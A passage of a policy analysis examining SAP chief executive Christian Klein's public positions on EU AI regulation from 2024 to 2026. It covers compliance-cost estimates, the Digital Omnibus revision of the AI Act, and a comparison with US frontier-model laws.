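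Read literally, "Don't regulate the technology" rules out any requirements for foundation-model providers, even sensible ones. The two positions are compatible only if Klein meant that such requirements should be limited to what companies building on the models need in order to control outcomes. That would suit SAP's business. Klein had told the Financial Times that SAP did not need to do frontier-model research, and he described to Fortune how it connected its business data to other companies' language models. SAP has since announced that it will integrate Cohere's agent software into its platform. If SAP builds a hiring tool on another company's model, it has to answer for that tool even if the supplier withholds information about the model. However, "sensible" could also mean "few", and the entry gives no examples.

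SAP also had its own reason to ask for clear definitions. Klein told Fortune that the company was building a "foundational AI model" on business data. Under the Commission's rough test, a model that only makes predictions from tables of orders and payments would not count as general-purpose, however much computing power its training took. But if SAP's model could also generate text and took more than 10^23 operations to train, SAP would probably become a model maker under Chapter V as well as a customer of other model makers.

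## 2025 and 2026: from criticism to calls for revision

In July 2025 Klein and Roland Busch, chief executive of Siemens, gave a joint interview to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. News reports combined their remarks, so readers can easily mistake Busch's harsher ones for Klein's.

Reuters' *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* quotes Busch as calling the AI Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind". He also called the Data Act, the EU law on access to and sharing of data, "toxic" for digital business models. Klein warned against copying American spending on data infrastructure. He said a lack of infrastructure was not Europe's main problem, and he wanted legislators to reform the rules on access to data first. Both men reportedly wanted a new framework, but neither the Reuters article nor Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* quotes Klein on the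 AI Act itself, so they are not good evidence that he blamed it for Europe's lag.

He had sounded conciliatory earlier that month, after several dozen chief executives met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in Brussels. "I'm not against regulation," he told Vanham (2025) in *Europe’s corporations enter new era of cooperation with E.U. to bolster competitiveness*. He proposed that companies and the Commission draft rules in joint working groups. He also said he had repeatedly urged the Commission to stop competing with the United States on "giga factories" and chips for generative AI and focus on industrial AI, because Europe had the industrial data. If Europe's chance lies in industrial AI, a law on who may use machine and business data matters more to SAP than a law on models.

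### The letters asking for delay

Forty-six European chief executives asked the Commission that month for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. They wanted it to cover the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The latter were due to start in August 2025, but the accompanying code of practice had not yet appeared. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, now lists 58 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Personio, a German maker of personnel software that competes with SAP. Klein and Busch are not listed, although the head of Siemens Energy, a separate company from Siemens, is. Busch had declined to sign another letter, backed by Alphabet and Meta, because he thought it did not go far enough.

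Klein did sign a different letter, which asked the EU to postpone the Data Act. SAP's entry in the German lobby register likewise shows that the company sought to suspend the Data Act but never the AI Act. In July, the Commission refused to delay the AI Act, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

### From Reuters NEXT to the joint article of May 2026

At the Reuters NEXT conference in December 2025, only weeks after the Commission had proposed to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act, Klein complained about "regulating where nothing has to be regulated". This complaint is broader than his 2024 slogan, because it could apply to rules on uses as well as rules on technology. It is also less useful to legislators, because it doesn't identify the rule he would remove.

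Klein's main known statement on AI rules in 2026 is a joint text, Ericsson's *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, signed by the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (Sterling, 2026) reports that it appeared on 5 May in newspapers including Handelsblatt and Corriere della Sera, after the group had met von der Leyen. According to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*, negotiators were due to resume stalled talks on revising the Act the next day.

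The seven signatories wanted digital rules to work as "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements". They wrote that this meant preserving companies' freedom of contract to create data spaces, protect intellectual property and build industrial AI "without overlapping constraints". They also warned against regulating "ahead of innovation". They objected to how detailed the rules are and how much they overlap, but the article does not name the AI Act or distinguish between regulating technology and regulating outcomes. Rules on either uses or models can be rigid or loose, so a legislator could grant everything the signatories asked for without adopting Klein's principle. Mistral, the only signatory whose main business is general-purpose models, had more to gain than SAP from an explicit attack on model-level rules, but the article contains none.

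Some of the article's critics thought that lighter rules would not help much. The Stack quoted David Soldani of Rakuten Mobile, who said Europe's weakness was in computing platforms, and the investor Daniel Keiper-Knorr, who wanted a single European capital market. Keiper-Knorr's point is close to Klein's complaint that start-ups lack a large home market. Germany's TÜV Association argued instead that replacing the Act's common rules for high-risk AI with separate rules for each sector would leave gaps and create a new patchwork. Its members earn money from testing products, but Klein has also opposed a patchwork since 2024.

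Klein has said little else about AI rules in 2026, and he is not known to have commented on the revision the EU adopted that summer.

### What compliance costs

Klein is not known to have given a figure for the AI Act's cost to SAP or anyone else. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Commission, is the source of the best-known numbers. It put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. On that estimate, a company investing €1 million in a hiring tool would spend about €170,000 on compliance.

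Critics of the law soon exaggerated these numbers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied that this was too high. It had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a new quality management system, plus a further amount. A company that already had a system would not need to build a new one, which should help a large software vendor more than a start-up. CEPS also objected that the think tank had counted far too much of the economy as high-risk. In education, for instance, the draft classed as high-risk only systems that assess students or determine who is admitted.

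All these figures are estimates for the 2021 draft, made before any company had complied with the law and before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, so they do not measure what companies pay in 2026.

Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose companies of different sizes from sectors such as banking, health care, manufacturing and technology, and added civil society groups. Such a sample can show what kinds of problems companies have, but not how common or expensive those problems are. Co-author Robert Kilian had also signed the clock-stop letter for the German AI Association, so he was not neutral about delay.

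Even so, the study concluded that the AI Act "itself is not the main obstacle". Interviewees were broadly positive about it, and several valued having a single European framework. They struggled most with overlapping laws. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on banks' risk management. SAP blamed separate Commission units for drafting laws without enough coordination, and pointed out that a company might have to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law. These findings support the complaint about overlap that Klein signed in May 2026 much better than they support his earlier claim that Europe regulates the technology.

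The interviews also support his concern for small companies. The head of a health-technology firm said that a start-up in a high-risk field had to hire a regulatory officer as well as a technology chief "from day one". Some companies avoided high-risk systems. Large vendors may even gain, because interviewees noticed customers turning to them, assuming their products were more likely to comply.

The findings on models, however, count against Klein's slogan. Companies that adapted general-purpose models for high-risk uses often lacked technical information from the makers, and small firms said they had no effective legal way to get it. Hacker and colleagues identified a gap in Article 25(2), which requires the original provider of an AI system to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one but does not require the same of a model's maker. Closing that gap would require regulating model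 makers more.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the Digital Omnibus would save businesses up to €1.34 billion a year in administrative costs, plus €1.04 billion once. These figures cover the whole package, which also changes data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. Three years of the annual savings plus the one-off sum come to roughly €5 billion by 2029. The staff document describes this total as "at least" €5 billion, while the Commission's news article, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), describes it as "up to" €5 billion.

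Only a small part of this comes from the estimated savings under the AI Act. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation for small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown that category. SAP is far too large to qualify. The estimates are for the Commission's proposal, which legislators later changed, and they cover only paperwork. They do not measure how many products companies abandoned or moved abroad because of the Act, which is the loss Klein has in mind when he speaks of competitiveness.

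### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission presented the package on 19 November 2025. eeNews Europe reported that the Commission proposed starting the AI Act's high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and other tools were available, with a delay of at most 16 months. Technical standards turn a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a developer can test. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted that the proposal did not change the Act's risk categories or substantive duties.

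The European Parliament and the Council replaced the flexible start with fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The legislators said they delayed the duties because standards were late and national authorities were missing.

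They also rejected some of the Commission's ideas. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission had wanted to let providers skip registering systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules under Article 6(3), but providers must still register them, though with less information. Companies must still support their employees' understanding of AI, but the law now says they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

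Other changes reduce overlap or help developers use data. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. This matters more to Siemens than to SAP. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers of any AI system, and providers of models, process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so. SAP could use such data to check whether a tool that is not high-risk treats some groups worse, if no other data would do and SAP deletes the sensitive data afterwards.

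In December 2026, the main parts of the Act stand as follows:

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | In force since February 2025. Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, began on 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
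| Transparency | In force since August 2026. Generative systems already on sale by then had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Starts on 2 August 2028 |

Parliament's groups disagreed about whether this went too far. Agence Europe reported that the Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, while several groups on the right and the liberal Renew group thought the simplification was too modest. Civil society groups interviewed by Hacker and colleagues had warned beforehand that extending the deadlines could undermine the Act, and had suggested temporary relief for small companies only.

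The delay leaves job applicants with less protection. Until December 2027, employers can rank them with tools whose makers have not had to examine the training data for bias under the Act. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but applicants usually have to discover the problem themselves. The delay also gives vendors more time to qualify for the exemption for older systems. The revision clarifies that this exemption also covers later units of the same design.

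Companies that prepared early have a different grievance. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment firm Empion told Hacker and colleagues that those who took the law seriously were "at a clear disadvantage", because others ignored it while there were no authorities to enforce it. She said this before the delay, which gives companies that had not prepared another 16 months. Postponement is still reasonable, because a company that certified a hiring tool in August 2026 would have had to guess what the missing standards would require, and might have had to do the work twice. But that argument is about readiness, and would apply equally to a law that regulated only outcomes.

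### Uses delayed, models not

The Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules on uses and left its rules on models in force. In December 2026, the maker of a general-purpose model must document its training and can face fines from the Commission, while SAP can sell a tool that ranks job applicants without the conformity assessment that the Act will later require. The Omnibus therefore relieves companies mostly of the rules that best fit Klein's principle. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the Act's risk-based approach as unchanged.

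SAP relies on that approach in its own compliance work. In its compliance FAQ of December 2025, SAP classifies AI features by their intended purpose, as the Act does. The delay gives SAP more time to prepare its high-risk features but does not change how it has to classify features.

Klein got some of what he wanted on fragmentation. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If SAP built such a model and used it in its own products, it would deal mainly with one European supervisor, but it would still normally answer to national authorities for products built on other companies' models. The regulation adopted in July does less to meet his request for better access to data, because the Commission put its main changes to the GDPR and the Data Act in a separate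 proposal.

The new ban on sexual images made without consent comes closest to his slogan. The legislators stated that it should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended for making such sexual images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. But the regulation's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A rule defined by its outcome can therefore still affect how a company builds its technology, which Klein told Fortune in 2024 he did not want.

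### The comparison with the United States

When Klein made his argument in 2024, he assumed that Europe was regulating a technology that the United States left free. By the end of 2026, this is much less true of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers of these models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU uses the same measure, with a threshold of 10^25. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A third state law, in Illinois, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

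The federal government has also intervened before or soon after release. An executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework under which agencies could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. European developers can at least find their duties in the Act's text.

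But the American laws are narrower and burden smaller firms less. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. The EU places basic duties on smaller makers of general-purpose models too, and its maximum fines for large companies rise with their turnover. Klein's worry about European start-ups is therefore still partly justified for those that build models.

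The gap is harder to measure for business software. The three state laws do not cover tools that rank job applicants, but other American rules do. New York City, for example, has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The EU's high-risk duties go much further, but they do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act imposes little more on a Berlin start-up selling such a tool than transparency duties, bans on certain practices and the softened duty to train its staff.
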